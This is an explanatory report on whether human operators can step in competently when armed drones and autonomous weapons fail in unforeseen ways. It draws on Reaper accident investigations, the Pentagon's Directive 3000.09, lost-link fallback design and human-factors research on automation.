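# Can people step in competently when drones and autonomous weapons meet unforeseen situations?

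## What it means for a person to step in when a machine meets the unforeseen

The MQ-9A Reaper is a large armed drone that a pilot and a sensor operator fly from a ground station. In July 2022 a US Air Force crew cut a Reaper's engine to glide it to a landing. They then believed a display that wrongly showed the engine still running, and lost the aircraft when they tried to climb away, according to Air Combat Command's *ACC releases Abbreviated Accident Investigation Board Report for MQ-9A crash* (2023). In August 2025 a crew in South Dakota glided another Reaper with a dead engine over the Middle East for nearly ten minutes to a forced landing, as White reported in *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East* (2026).

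In drones, air defence systems and a growing range of other weapons, the machine does the routine work and a fallback takes over when the machine cannot cope. The fallback may be a preset machine behaviour, such as circling or flying home, but it is often the operator, meaning anyone who controls or supervises the system, whether on the spot or from another continent. An operator intervenes competently by noticing the problem, understanding it, choosing a suitable action and carrying it out before harm is done. Whether operators can do this also matters to the legal debate over "meaningful human control", the contested requirement that people keep enough influence over a weapon's use of force to be accountable for it.

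### Kinds of control

In teleoperation, the operator steers a vehicle or weapon directly and continuously through a communications link. In supervisory control, the machine runs the task while the operator sets goals, watches and steps in when needed. Engineers working on space robots in the 1960s turned to supervisory control partly because the round-trip delay of radio signals was too long for direct steering. Many drones combine the two. In August 2025, the Reaper tried to restart its own engine five seconds after the trouble began, and its crew tried manually some minutes later, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*.

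A lost link, a break in the connection between an operator and a remote vehicle, ends teleoperation at once. A supervised machine can carry on, but only with the instructions and preset behaviours it already has.

Writers on weapons usually describe the operator's position in relation to a loop. The US Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the loop terms to Pentagon categories. In practice, the terms differ in what happens when the operator does nothing.

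| Term | If the operator does nothing | Pentagon category |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | The machine does not attack | Semi-autonomous |
| On the loop | The machine attacks | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Out of the loop | The machine attacks, and the design does not count on anyone to stop it | Autonomous |

The harm a slow or confused operator causes depends on whether the operator is in the loop or on the loop. In the loop, the likely result is a missed target or, for a defensive weapon, an incoming missile that gets through. On the loop, the likely result is an attack that the operator should have stopped. The Patriot air defence system can run either way. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that in semi-automatic mode it will not fire until the operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator halts it. Hawley, a US Army psychologist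 with more than 35 years of work on air defence, treats "on the loop" as another name for supervisory control.

These terms are hard to apply consistently. A "fire and forget" missile counts as semi-autonomous because a person picked its target, even if nobody can call it back after launch. Hawley reserves "autonomy" for systems in which people have no ability to intervene, whereas the Pentagon's definition requires only that the weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention. This report uses the Pentagon's definition. An encyclopedia entry, *Warfare* (2026), classes a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in its sector as out of the loop, even though it has an off switch, but concedes that the line between on and out of the loop is one of degree.

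The same hardware can also fall into different categories depending on the orders its users receive. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* reports that the American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", but that its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final call on each target. That requirement puts the operator in the loop.

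Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object to the loop metaphor altogether. They point out that it merges being kept informed, as when a colleague keeps someone "in the loop", with having control, as when a person's command changes what a motor does. A label such as "human on the loop" doesn't specify what the person can see, when they can intervene or whether intervening has any effect. They are mainly concerned with civilian decision software, and they accept that remotely controlled robots contain a real loop. But the objection also applies to weapons, because a supervisor who has a stop button but no useful picture of events has control without information.

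To step in competently, a person needs what psychologists call situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. After a period of watching a machine do the work, people respond more slowly and less well, which psychologists call the out-of-the-loop problem. The term describes a person's state of mind and is not directly related to whether officials class a weapon as "out of the loop", so the problem can also affect the supervisor of an on-the-loop weapon.

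### Three kinds of event

A routine failure, such as a link that drops for a second, comes up often enough that crews deal with it from habit, or the machine clears it without help.

An operator may never face a rare failure that has a checklist, but engineers expected it and crews rehearse the steps. Engine failure on a Reaper is an example. The crew in August 2025 had checklists for the failure, for restarting the engine in the air and for the forced landing. They also had a procedure to follow when they lost the link below 2,000 feet.

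An unforeseen event is a situation that neither the designers nor the operator's training and checklists provided for. One possible example involved a Predator, the Reaper's smaller predecessor. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that a loss of coolant exposed a temperature sensor to the outside air. The aircraft's computer registered a cold start, overrode the pilot's commands and enriched the fuel flow. The crew consulted an instructor and did their troubleshooting properly, but ended up guiding the drone to a forced landing at sea. The case is unforeseen only if no engineer had anticipated that chain of causes, which is hard for outsiders to establish.

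A machine can fail in situations that are not unforeseen in this sense. Hawley calls Patriot's engagement software "brittle", meaning that it cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous tactical situations. People who knew the system expected such situations and left them to the operators, who Hawley says could resolve them "if they have the time and expertise to do so". An ambiguous radar track is a known difficulty, but a fault would be unforeseen if it produced a convincing track where there was no aircraft, in a way nobody had considered.

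Even a failure that was planned for can depart from the plan. The August 2025 crew attempted a second manual restart that no checklist required. Operators also have to work out for themselves which kind of event they are facing. The July 2022 crew diagnosed "stuck torque", an engine fault they knew, and handled the emergency accordingly. People often interpret something new as the most similar thing they know, so an unforeseen event can look like a known failure handled badly, both to the operator at the time and later in the records.

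Most published evidence concerns routine failures and rare failures with a checklist, for reasons that have little to do with their importance. An experimenter who wants to compare forty people has to script a failure, repeat it, and score each response against a right answer. The failure can surprise the participants, at least the first time, but somebody had to think of it in advance. Accident investigators compare what a crew did with what the procedures required, so they lack that standard where no procedure existed. Unforeseen events are also few and unlike one another, so nobody can compute a meaningful success rate for them. Once one has happened, engineers write a checklist for it, and the next occurrence is no longer unforeseen. In war, secrecy further limits the published evidence.

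### Conditions for a competent intervention

An operator can step in competently only if they notice the problem, understand it, and have enough time, a working link and controls, and the authority to act. Reaper accidents provide examples of most of these conditions failing.

Operators can miss a problem for mundane reasons. Before a crash north of Kandahar in November 2015, the crew missed a high oil pressure reading because no audible warning accompanied it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lack of Warning Signal Contributed to 2015 Reaper Crash*. In July 2022, the crew had plenty of readings, but some were false, and they misunderstood the situation. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes such errors more likely, though a wrong display can also mislead a careful operator.

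Restoring a drone's link can do harm if the pilot's controls are not set for what the aircraft is doing. U.S. Air Force investigators found that a Reaper landing in August 2023 lost its uplink at touchdown and lifted off again. Six seconds after liftoff, the link came back and control passed automatically to the pilot. The pilot's throttle lever was at idle, so the engine went to idle, and the aircraft stalled four seconds later.

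An operator's authority to step in can be limited formally, when a superior must give permission to abort or to fire, or informally, when a supervisor's pressure keeps the operator from thinking freely. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* recounts how a Reaper crashed into the sea in the Middle East in September 2023 after an inexperienced pilot made errors at the controls and an overbearing supervisor made them worse.

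A person can meet all five conditions and still make the wrong control input. Air Combat Command reported that in another accident, a failure of the drone's targeting camera disoriented all four crew members during a low-altitude go-around, and the pilot pulled the throttle to idle when the procedure called for full power.

Because all five conditions must hold, moderate reliability on each gives poor reliability overall. If, for illustration, each condition holds nine times out of ten when the ones before it have held, all five hold in about 59 cases out of 100 (0.9⁵). The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons lists human error and faulty human-machine interaction among the possible causes of failure (Human Rights Watch, 2023).

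### The time budget

The time condition can be written as an inequality. An intervention succeeds only if

noticing + diagnosing + acting + link delay < time remaining before harm.

Response time starts when an operator could in principle detect the first sign of the unforeseen situation. It includes the link delay in both directions, since the picture takes time to reach the operator and the command takes time to get back to the machine.

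In an invented example, a munition dives 1,000 m straight down at a steady 50 m/s, so it strikes after 20 s. As the dive begins, something shows that the target is wrong. The operator takes 5 s to notice, 8 s to diagnose the problem and 3 s to act, and the link adds 3 s in total. The intervention therefore takes 19 s, which leaves a margin of 1 s.

A one-second margin is easily lost. If diagnosis takes 10 s, the command arrives a second after impact. If the munition dives at 55 m/s, it strikes after about 18 s, before the same operator's command arrives. One second at 50 m/s is also only 50 m of height. That may be enough to disarm a warhead, but to pull out of a vertical dive within 50 m, the munition would have to turn at about five times the acceleration of gravity. Response times also vary between people. If 19 s is an average, and the total follows a bell curve with a standard deviation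 of 3 s, about 37 interventions in 100 come too late, so a fallback designed around average times would be unreliable.

In real accidents, the time available to the crew varies widely, even for one type of aircraft. U.S. Air Force investigators described a Reaper that lost engine torque soon after takeoff and hit the ground about 30 seconds later. In another Air Force investigation, a Reaper descended for about 22 minutes, and the crew worked through several checklists before putting it down in the water. Both aircraft were lost, so having more time does not guarantee a recovery, but only the longer descent gave anyone a chance to reason about an unfamiliar fault. In the August 2023 landing accident, the aircraft stalled four seconds after the pilot regained control, and the pilot pushed the throttle forward seven seconds after that.

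Some defensive weapons act too fast for a person to step in. Hawley judges the engagement of a ballistic missile too complex and too short for direct human participation, and *Warfare* makes a similar point about the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome, which operate far too fast for a person to monitor and react. Better training shortens diagnosis by some seconds, but it does not help when the time remaining is shorter than a person needs just to notice the problem. In those cases, any useful human judgement has to come earlier, when somebody decides where and when to switch the system on.

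### What each kind of evidence can settle

Design documents and directives record what planners expect of the operator and which failures they planned for, but they cannot show that a crew at the end of a long shift will meet those expectations. Theories of attention and skill explain why monitoring a machine makes people less alert and less skilled, and which arrangements are likely to go wrong, but not how often. Controlled experiments are the best source on how much time people need to step in, because researchers can measure the seconds between a failure and a response and change one factor at a time. However, the participants face scripted failures and know that nobody will die.

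In trials and deployed fleets, operators have to divide their attention. Both provide evidence about fan-out, the number of vehicles one operator can manage at once, but a fleet that runs smoothly provides evidence mainly about routine operation.

Accident records are very useful because they cover trained crews in real operations, but they are badly skewed because investigators study accidents, so failed interventions are counted and successful ones are not. Official inquiries into friendly fire, meaning mistaken attacks on one's own or allied forces, can reconstruct an engagement in detail, but there are few of them and the investigators already know how it ended. Reports from the war in Ukraine probably provide the closest evidence on unforeseen situations, because each side tries to put the other's machines in situations their designers did not plan for. However, many of these reports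 come from units, manufacturers and governments with reasons to overstate how well their weapons perform.

Much of the answer about unforeseen events therefore has to be inferred from anticipated failures. Operators who misdiagnose a fault that has a checklist are unlikely to do better on one that has none, but success with a checklist doesn't show that they could manage without one. Noticing that something is wrong is a partial exception, since a bizarre event can be easier to spot than a familiar gauge creeping out of range.

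## What military designs and directives expect of the operator

Military planners generally name a person as the fallback when automation fails. Their documents describe in broad terms the information and training that person needs, but contain almost nothing about how much time the person needs. The best known of these documents, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, does not require any test in which operators face a failure without warning.

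### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012. Its first major update came in January 2023 (Scharre, 2023, *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*). Scharre led the working group that drafted the original.

In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. The quotations below come from the January 2023 text, which a newer version may have replaced.

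The memorandum requires the new version to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command, according to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026), and military AI has to be "steerable, and controllable". CSIS explains controllability as the ability to monitor a system's outcomes and take corrective action. That explanation does not specify how quickly a person must be able to make the correction.

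The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. The requirement does not oblige anyone to watch the weapon after launch. A commander who chooses the area, the time and the type of target has arguably exercised judgment already, and the directive's review criteria refer to judgment in both the planning and the use of a weapon.

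A second rule in the directive requires a weapon to complete its engagement within a timeframe, a geographic area and other limits that match what its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement".

Stopping and calling the operator both depend on the weapon detecting that it has left its limits. Suppose a commander sends a munition to attack armoured vehicles inside a 10 km square within 30 minutes. Engineers can easily program checks on time and position. But if the munition mistakes a tractor for an armoured vehicle in the middle of the square after 12 minutes, it passes both checks, so it neither stops nor calls the operator. These safeguards work best for failures that engineers can express as a measurable limit, which are mostly failures they have thought of.

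Two of the directive's definitions, read together, show most clearly that it relies on a person to handle unforeseen events. Designers must give the operators of an operator-supervised weapon the ability to "intervene and terminate engagements", even when the weapon has failed, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The definition of failure includes "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". The supervisor is therefore supposed to be able to stop the weapon in time when something unexpected happens. But the requirement applies to the design, and nobody has to show how often real operators manage to use this ability.

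Autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt if they defend bases or crewed platforms against "time-critical or saturation attacks" by firing at equipment, such as incoming missiles. Because the exemption applies only to supervised weapons, the supervisor is a safeguard in the engagements that leave the least time to step in. Other arguments for the exemption are that these weapons fire at objects, that they do so close to what they are defending, and that navies have used some of them for decades.

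The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch criticised the directive's 2023 text for keeping such waivers and for leaving key terms ambiguous. The directive does not cover unarmed drones or mines.

#### Time, information and training

The directive is most useful on the information operators receive. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface readily and tell which actions are theirs and which are the machine's. The interface must also give "transparent feedback on system status" and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These rules would address some of the failures in the Reaper accidents, such as the display that showed a failed engine as running.

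The directive requires the military services to certify that operators have learned the system's capabilities and the rules for using it. The services must also review the training periodically so that operators and commanders understand the limits of the system's autonomy under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do. An operator who knows a system's weaknesses is more likely to recognise a new failure. However, knowing those weaknesses does not give the operator practice in taking over, and the directive does not set a number of practice hours or takeovers.

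The directive does not specify a length of time or a method for calculating one. "Before unacceptable levels of damage occur" is a deadline, but the directive does not require designers to compare it with the seconds an operator needs to notice a problem, diagnose it and act. It also does not limit how long a person may stay on watch or how many weapons one person may supervise.

#### Tests with surprises

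The directive requires testers to examine whether a weapon works "against adaptive adversaries" and to include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behaviour that arises from the interaction of a system's parts and that its designers did not predict. This wording concerns how the system behaves, so a test team could satisfy it by running thousands of simulations with no operator present. The team could instead hold an exercise in which a good opposing team creates unforeseen situations for the operators as well as the machine.

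Before a system is fielded, senior officials must also verify that a demonstration has shown its interface, doctrine and training let people exercise appropriate judgment. The directive does not require the demonstration to include an unannounced failure, so a crew could pass by following rehearsed steps.

The directive also requires two measures against surprises that do not involve the operator. Testing must show that engineers can reprogram a weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour that appears in later use, and the services must keep monitoring for changes in the operating environment. These measures help later crews, but the first crew to meet a problem still has to manage with the system it has.

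#### Lost communications

Under the 2012 version of the Department of Defense directive, if an uncrewed platform carrying a semi-autonomous weapon lost its communications link, the weapon had to be limited to targets that an authorised operator had already selected. The 2023 version has no such rule and mentions jamming and "communications degradation" only as possible causes of failure.

The practical difference may be small, because a weapon built to choose its own targets once the link drops counts as autonomous and so generally needs senior approval. A change in wording may even have tightened the policy. The Department of Defense's 2012 text required a weapon that could not finish in time to terminate the engagement or "seek additional human operator input", so a weapon could seek input, get no reply and arguably carry on. The 2023 text requires it to obtain the input, so a weapon that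 has lost its link and cannot stay within its limits has to stop. This rule does not prevent a weapon that is still within its limits from attacking while nobody can reach it.

In 2012, the directive required testing and training to "ensure" that weapons function as anticipated, but since 2023 it has required only that they provide "sufficient confidence" of this. The newer standard is more realistic, since no test programme can cover every situation, but it makes the fallback more important.

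#### The Senate's proposal

In June 2026 the US Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would put much of the directive into law and define the operator's role more concretely. Liang reports that systems would have to let operators supervise them, include a way to intervene or terminate, have fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control, and provide adequate monitoring data. The House version was less detailed and left more to the Pentagon.

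Manual control works as a fallback only if the link is working and a person can still fly or aim the system by hand. For many small munitions, neither condition is met. A separate section of the Senate draft, on skill, would have the Pentagon assess how using AI affects whether soldiers keep essential abilities.

The draft would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could partly correct the bias in accident records, because near misses are often cases where someone intervened successfully. The Pentagon's testing office would check that systems work as expected under realistic conditions, but the Pentagon had asked for a two-thirds cut to that office's budget.

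### British and NATO guidance

British policy uses different words for a similar idea. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, quotes JSP 936, a British rulebook from November 2024, as calling for "appropriate human oversight". A wider British policy, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, refers to meaningful human control achieved "through context-appropriate human involvement". One of its principles is that the people responsible for an AI system must adequately understand it and its outputs, and that designers must build in ways for them to do so.

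"Context-appropriate" gives British commanders the same latitude that "appropriate" gives American ones. This latitude is justified because a gun that shoots down missiles needs a different kind of supervision from a drone that hunts vehicles over several hours. But a designer can describe almost any arrangement as appropriate unless somebody states how much time and information the operator needs in that context.

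NATO's principles for military AI, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and state that "clear human responsibility shall apply", according to The Cove. A rule about responsibility determines who must answer for an outcome without giving that person the means to change it, so an operator could have to answer for a machine that no one could have stopped in time.

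NATO's airworthiness standard for larger fixed-wing drones, STANAG 4671, requires manufacturers to set out a strategy for a lost control link. The aircraft must try to reconnect by itself, and the crew must get a clear audible and visual alarm. The alarm covers one part of intervening, noticing the problem, for one well-known failure. A NATO research group that reported in 2012 looked for control methods and displays that would let one person supervise several uncrewed vehicles. Such work helps designers build a usable workstation, but an operator who can supervise several vehicles in normal conditions may still be overwhelmed when one of them behaves unexpectedly.

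### What supervisors say they need

In 2012 the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, published a study of autonomy in military systems. *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems* (Cook and Smallman, 2013) summarises several of its findings. The board found that the military was underusing automation that already worked, including tools for detecting vehicle faults, managing communications and planning for contingencies, so crews were doing by hand some of the fault-finding that a machine could have done. The board also criticised treating autonomy as a scale of fixed levels.

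Cook and Smallman, who worked for a research company in San Diego with US Navy funding, wanted to know what a future supervisor of several vehicles would need in order to monitor them and intervene. They interviewed 27 people with between one and 14 years of experience with uncrewed systems, from small boats to the Reaper. Most had worked as vehicle operators.

The interviews ran in three stages. First, six experts helped draw up a chart of the job, divided into monitoring, detecting problems, assessing them and deciding what to do. Thirteen experts from a drone manufacturer then rated each task on a five-step scale from fully human to fully autonomous, once for how it was done at the time and once for how it should be done about 20 years later. Finally, eight Air Force instructors worked through what information an automatic problem detector should give its supervisor.

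The manufacturer's experts rated most tasks at the time as fully human. For the future, they wanted much more automation in detecting and assessing problems, but they wanted people to stay more involved in choosing a course of action, and more so as the stakes rose. This division seems sensible, but the supervisor would have to make the hardest decisions without having done the detecting and assessing that used to lead up to them.

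Existing displays were already a poor basis for stepping in. Alerts came without priorities or context, so crews had to find the cause themselves. For example, Reaper pilots got an alert when the aircraft was not close to its assigned altitude. Sometimes the aircraft was temporarily prioritizing speed over altitude and would correct itself. At other times the speed lever on the ground was not fully forward, and the aircraft would not recover unless the pilot acted. The alert was the same in both cases, so pilots could notice the problem quickly but were slow to diagnose it because they had to check several other displays.

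Crews had found ways around such problems. Some wrote starting values on their screens with dry-erase markers so they could see whether a reading had drifted. One participant said it felt as if "90% of our training" went into developing and teaching workarounds. This is only one person's impression, but it suggests that these operators were good at improvising and that they did much of it to compensate for the equipment.

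The instructors wanted to see the type and severity of a problem immediately, but were content to look up details such as its exact expected duration when they needed them. Cook and Smallman also argue for displays that show trends, so that a supervisor can spot a reading drifting from normal before it sets off an alarm. This is probably their most useful proposal for unforeseen events, because a person can notice an odd pattern that no one has defined, whereas an alarm needs a threshold set in advance.

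The study cannot show whether people make a good fallback, because it assumed that they do. The interviewers told participants that a human supervisor would always be critical, since some events would be beyond even the best automation. The participants then described the support such a supervisor would need, but nobody measured whether that support worked. The displays they discussed are also more than a decade old. One of the study's arguments still applies, however. Automation will improve over 20 years but supervisors' attention and memory will not, and adding an automatic monitor gives them one more machine to supervise.

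### Drones that fly with fighters

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are jet-powered drones meant to fly alongside crewed fighters and carry sensors or missiles. General Atomics' prototype first flew in August 2025 and Anduril's in October. In the Air Force's concept, software flies the drone, a pilot in a nearby fighter gives it tasks such as holding a position or searching an area, and people decide whether to use weapons.

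Controlling a drone from a nearby fighter has advantages over controlling it from a ground station on another continent. The link can be short and the delay small, and the pilot has first-hand knowledge of the fight. But the pilot also has to fly the fighter, and has the least attention to spare when the enemy appears or starts jamming, which is also when the drone is most likely to meet something unexpected.

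A fighter pilot cannot realistically steer a second jet by hand, so intervening would mostly mean giving the drone a new task or sending it home. Both depend on software that still responds correctly. If the software is the problem, the remaining fallbacks are another operator elsewhere or a preset behaviour. Public accounts of the programme explain the pilot's authority over weapons much better than how much time the pilot would have to deal with a drone that behaves unexpectedly.

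The Pentagon's 2026 reorganisation could change who does this work. In September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to bring the services' drone programmes together and start operating by October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the project's leaders were due to direct the services on career fields for robotics by 4 December. A career field lets people specialise in one kind of work and win promotion in it, so operators could gain the experience needed to diagnose unfamiliar faults.

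Whether the new command's specialists can take over competently when drones fail depends on what their work involves. The command's stated mission is to build and sustain "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", and the memo's milestones cover authorities, staffing and dates. The reported plans do not include a standard for how operators should handle failures. A specialist who spends a career watching large numbers of drones that nearly always work may get little practice at taking over.

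In its paper, CSIS argues that the revised directive should treat software as an autonomous weapon if it chooses targets and assigns drones to them. An operator of such software would supervise a stream of target-weapon pairings, with no single vehicle to take control of. Stopping one drone would do little good if the software had misidentified a whole class of targets.

### When the machine is the fallback

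Engineers have long known that they cannot always count on a person, and many systems have a preset behaviour for when nobody can respond. The most common trigger is a lost link. The details vary by model, but a large drone typically goes through a sequence like this:

1. The aircraft stops receiving valid commands and starts a timer. Links often drop for a moment, so it does nothing else at first.
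2. When the timer runs out, the aircraft switches to its lost-link program. It steadies itself and tries to reconnect, sometimes through a second radio or a satellite.
3. An alarm alerts the crew. In the United States the aircraft's transponder also sends a special code to air traffic controllers, who clear other traffic out of the way.
4. The aircraft climbs or descends to a stored altitude and follows a stored route to a place where it can circle safely and has a good chance of reconnecting.
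5. If the link returns, the crew checks the aircraft's state and takes over. Control can come back abruptly, as it did in the August 2023 Reaper accident.
6. If the link stays down until fuel runs low, the aircraft lands by itself if it can. Otherwise it flies to a spot chosen for a crash.

The crew still uses its judgment in this sequence, but mostly before the link drops. The crew has to choose the route home and update it as the aircraft moves, because a straight line back that was safe at takeoff may cross a mountain two hours later.

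Cheap drones often have much less to fall back on when they lose their link. CSIS's phrase "scrap that falls out of the sky or drifts off course" fairly describes a basic attack drone that a pilot steers by video, once someone cuts the link. CSIS applies it to most of today's uncrewed systems, which is too sweeping because large military drones and many small commercial ones can fly home.

The preset response fails when conditions no longer match what the programmers assumed. In an invented example, a small drone is 3 km from home and flies at 15 m/s. It needs 200 s to return in still air, and its program keeps 400 s of battery in reserve. If the link drops in a 10 m/s headwind, the drone moves at only 5 m/s over the ground and would need 600 s to return. Its battery runs out after 2 km, a kilometre short of home. An operator with a link could have landed it somewhere safe on the way, or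 flown it lower, where the wind is usually weaker. A better program could account for the wind, but only once an engineer had thought of the problem.

The fallback can also have the same fault as the system it is meant to protect. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout helicopter drone lost its link to its operators during a test flight in Maryland. A software fault kept it from following its lost-link routine, and it flew into restricted airspace near Washington before they regained control.

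Each preset response rests on its own assumptions.

| Preset response | What the programmers assume | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fly home | The drone knows where it is, and the way back is safe | False satellite signals lead it elsewhere, or it meets a new threat on the route |
| Circle and wait | The link will return before the fuel runs out | The enemy keeps jamming |
| Land at once | The ground below is clear and in friendly hands | The drone lands on people or the enemy captures it |
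| Continue the mission | Nothing important has changed since the last command | Civilians have entered the target area |
| Self-destruct or disarm | The weapon will be harmless when it comes down | The mechanism fails, or debris falls on friendly troops |

An enemy can also exploit a fixed response. If a drone always goes home when it loses its link, the enemy can drive it off just by jamming that link.

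Weapons designers also use limits that work without a link to the operator. A geographic limit stops a weapon from attacking, or flying, outside a set area. It relies on the weapon's estimate of its position, so a false satellite signal can cause the weapon to operate outside that area. An automatic abort cancels an attack when a sensor reading falls outside a set range, such as when a seeker loses its target. It works well when the system can measure its uncertainty, but poorly when the system makes an error with high confidence, such as when a munition classifies a tractor as an armoured vehicle.

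Disarming is the oldest of these fallbacks. The Hague Convention of 1907 on naval mines banned unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them. Anchored mines had to become harmless once they broke loose. The treaty relied on a mechanism in the mine rather than on a sailor to chase it. Disarming copes with unforeseen events better than most fallbacks because it works without anyone having to diagnose what went wrong.

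That approach suits a weapon that does no harm when inactive. It is less suitable for an aircraft in flight, since even a disarmed drone has to come down somewhere, or for a defensive gun, which exposes the ship it protects if it shuts itself off. Designers of such systems usually combine the two kinds of fallback, so that a person handles problems the software cannot, and a preset behaviour takes over when that person is out of reach. The combination fails if something unforeseen happens while the link is down, which is likely in war because an enemy who jams the link will often be trying to deceive the machine's sensors as well.

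## Theories of why people fail or succeed at taking over

Designers who leave the hardest problems to a person assume the person can still solve them. Psychologists and engineers have doubted this for more than 40 years, but they disagree about why operators fail. Training can help if operators lack practice, but if they fail because they have stopped following events, the military has to change what they do during normal operation. Some situations might be too hard for even a skilled and alert operator.

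### Lost practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation can make the operator's job harder. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. In her account, designers see the operator as unreliable, so they automate every task they can specify. The operator is left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

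Taking over requires skills that fade without use. When changing an industrial plant's output, an experienced operator makes a few well-timed adjustments and reaches the new level smoothly, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. A once-skilled operator who now only watches may perform like a beginner. That person also struggles to interpret the instruments, because a strange reading could come from a fault in the plant or from the operator's own clumsy correction.

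Knowledge fades too, since people recall best what they use often. An operator also needs to know what the plant is currently doing, which takes time to work out. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time.

Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Designers therefore add alarms, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it. When it can no longer compensate, the operator takes over a machine that is already close to its limits.

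Operators take over when something is wrong and ordinary actions may not work. They need more skill than usual in these situations, but automation has made them less skilled.

Operators get less practice at taking over as machines become more reliable. If a machine fails once per 100 hours, an operator on duty 1,000 hours a year sees ten failures a year on average. If the machine becomes a hundred times more reliable, the same operator sees one failure in ten years. At that rate, if failures occur at random, about 74% of operators finish a three-year posting without seeing one (e^−0.3). Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

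Simulators could replace much of this practice. One simulated failure a month gives an operator twelve a year, more than the unreliable machine did, and at an hour each they take up little more than 1% of duty time. But an operator who handles failures well in a simulator, where everyone expects them, may still miss one at the end of a quiet night shift.

Bainbridge did not estimate how fast skills fade, and the supervisors she described had often run their plants by hand before automation arrived. She warned that later generations would lack that experience. Many operators of small munitions have never had comparable experience, because they have never steered the weapon themselves. She thought a reliable automatic response, rather than the operator, must deal with failures that unfold within seconds. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought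 nobody should build the plant.

### Lost awareness

Mica Endsley, a specialist in situation awareness, calls a related problem the automation conundrum. As engineers add autonomy to a system and make it more reliable, its operators become less aware of what is happening and less likely to be able to take over when needed. Hawley, the Army psychologist who studied Patriot, has a similar concern about machines in a "dangerous middle ground", which work too well to hold an operator's attention but still need an operator.

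*Autonomous Horizons* (2015), published by Endsley's office when she was the US Air Force's chief scientist, attributes operators' loss of awareness to three causes: displays leave out information the operator needs, people are bad at prolonged monitoring, and an operator who no longer does the task receives information passively instead of working out what it means.

An operator can lose track of events within a single shift, while skills fade over months from lack of practice. A pilot who trained yesterday may therefore still be slow to respond today, and monthly simulator sessions would do little to prevent that.

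According to the U.S. Air Force report, people keep track of events better when software gathers information or carries out their decisions than when it generates options and chooses between them. Software that critiques a person's plan also works better than software that proposes one, because the person decides before seeing the software's output. On an armed drone, the operator would choose the target first, and the software would then point out possible problems.

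Designers can also have the machine take over from the person. F-16 fighters carry a system that takes control at the last instant before the aircraft would hit the ground, flies it clear and hands control back. The pilot stays in practice by doing the rest of the flying, and the system handles an emergency that is too fast for a person. However, this approach depends on engineers being able to define the emergency in advance, as they can with a collision with the ground.

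A rival explanation is that displays are mostly to blame. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* uses aviation examples to argue that crews often lack basic information, such as the automation's goal, whether it is nearing a limit and how to intervene. The Reaper alert fits this explanation well because it looked the same whether or not the pilot had to act. If the explanation is right, better displays should remove most of the conundrum, whereas Endsley's account implies that some of it would remain because the operator would still only be watching.

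There is some evidence that design can help people take over. A review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that adaptive automation, which shifts tasks between the machine and the operator as conditions change, helped operators recognise automation failures and recover from them. However, the review described the research as limited.

### Growing uncertainty

In *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (2014), Missy Cummings sorts tasks by the kind of thinking they require. She took skill, rules and knowledge from Jens Rasmussen and added expertise. Skill is control that a person exercises automatically, such as holding an aircraft's altitude and heading. Rules are procedures, such as those a pilot looks up in a manual when an engine light comes on. Knowledge is reasoning from a mental model when procedures aren't enough. Expertise is the fast judgement people develop by using their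 knowledge in widely varying conditions.

Uncertainty rises with each level, and Cummings argues that the advantage shifts from computers to people as it does. In a later paper for the think tank Chatham House, she applied the same argument to military robots and considered people superior at tasks that require judgement under significant uncertainty (Cummings, 2017).

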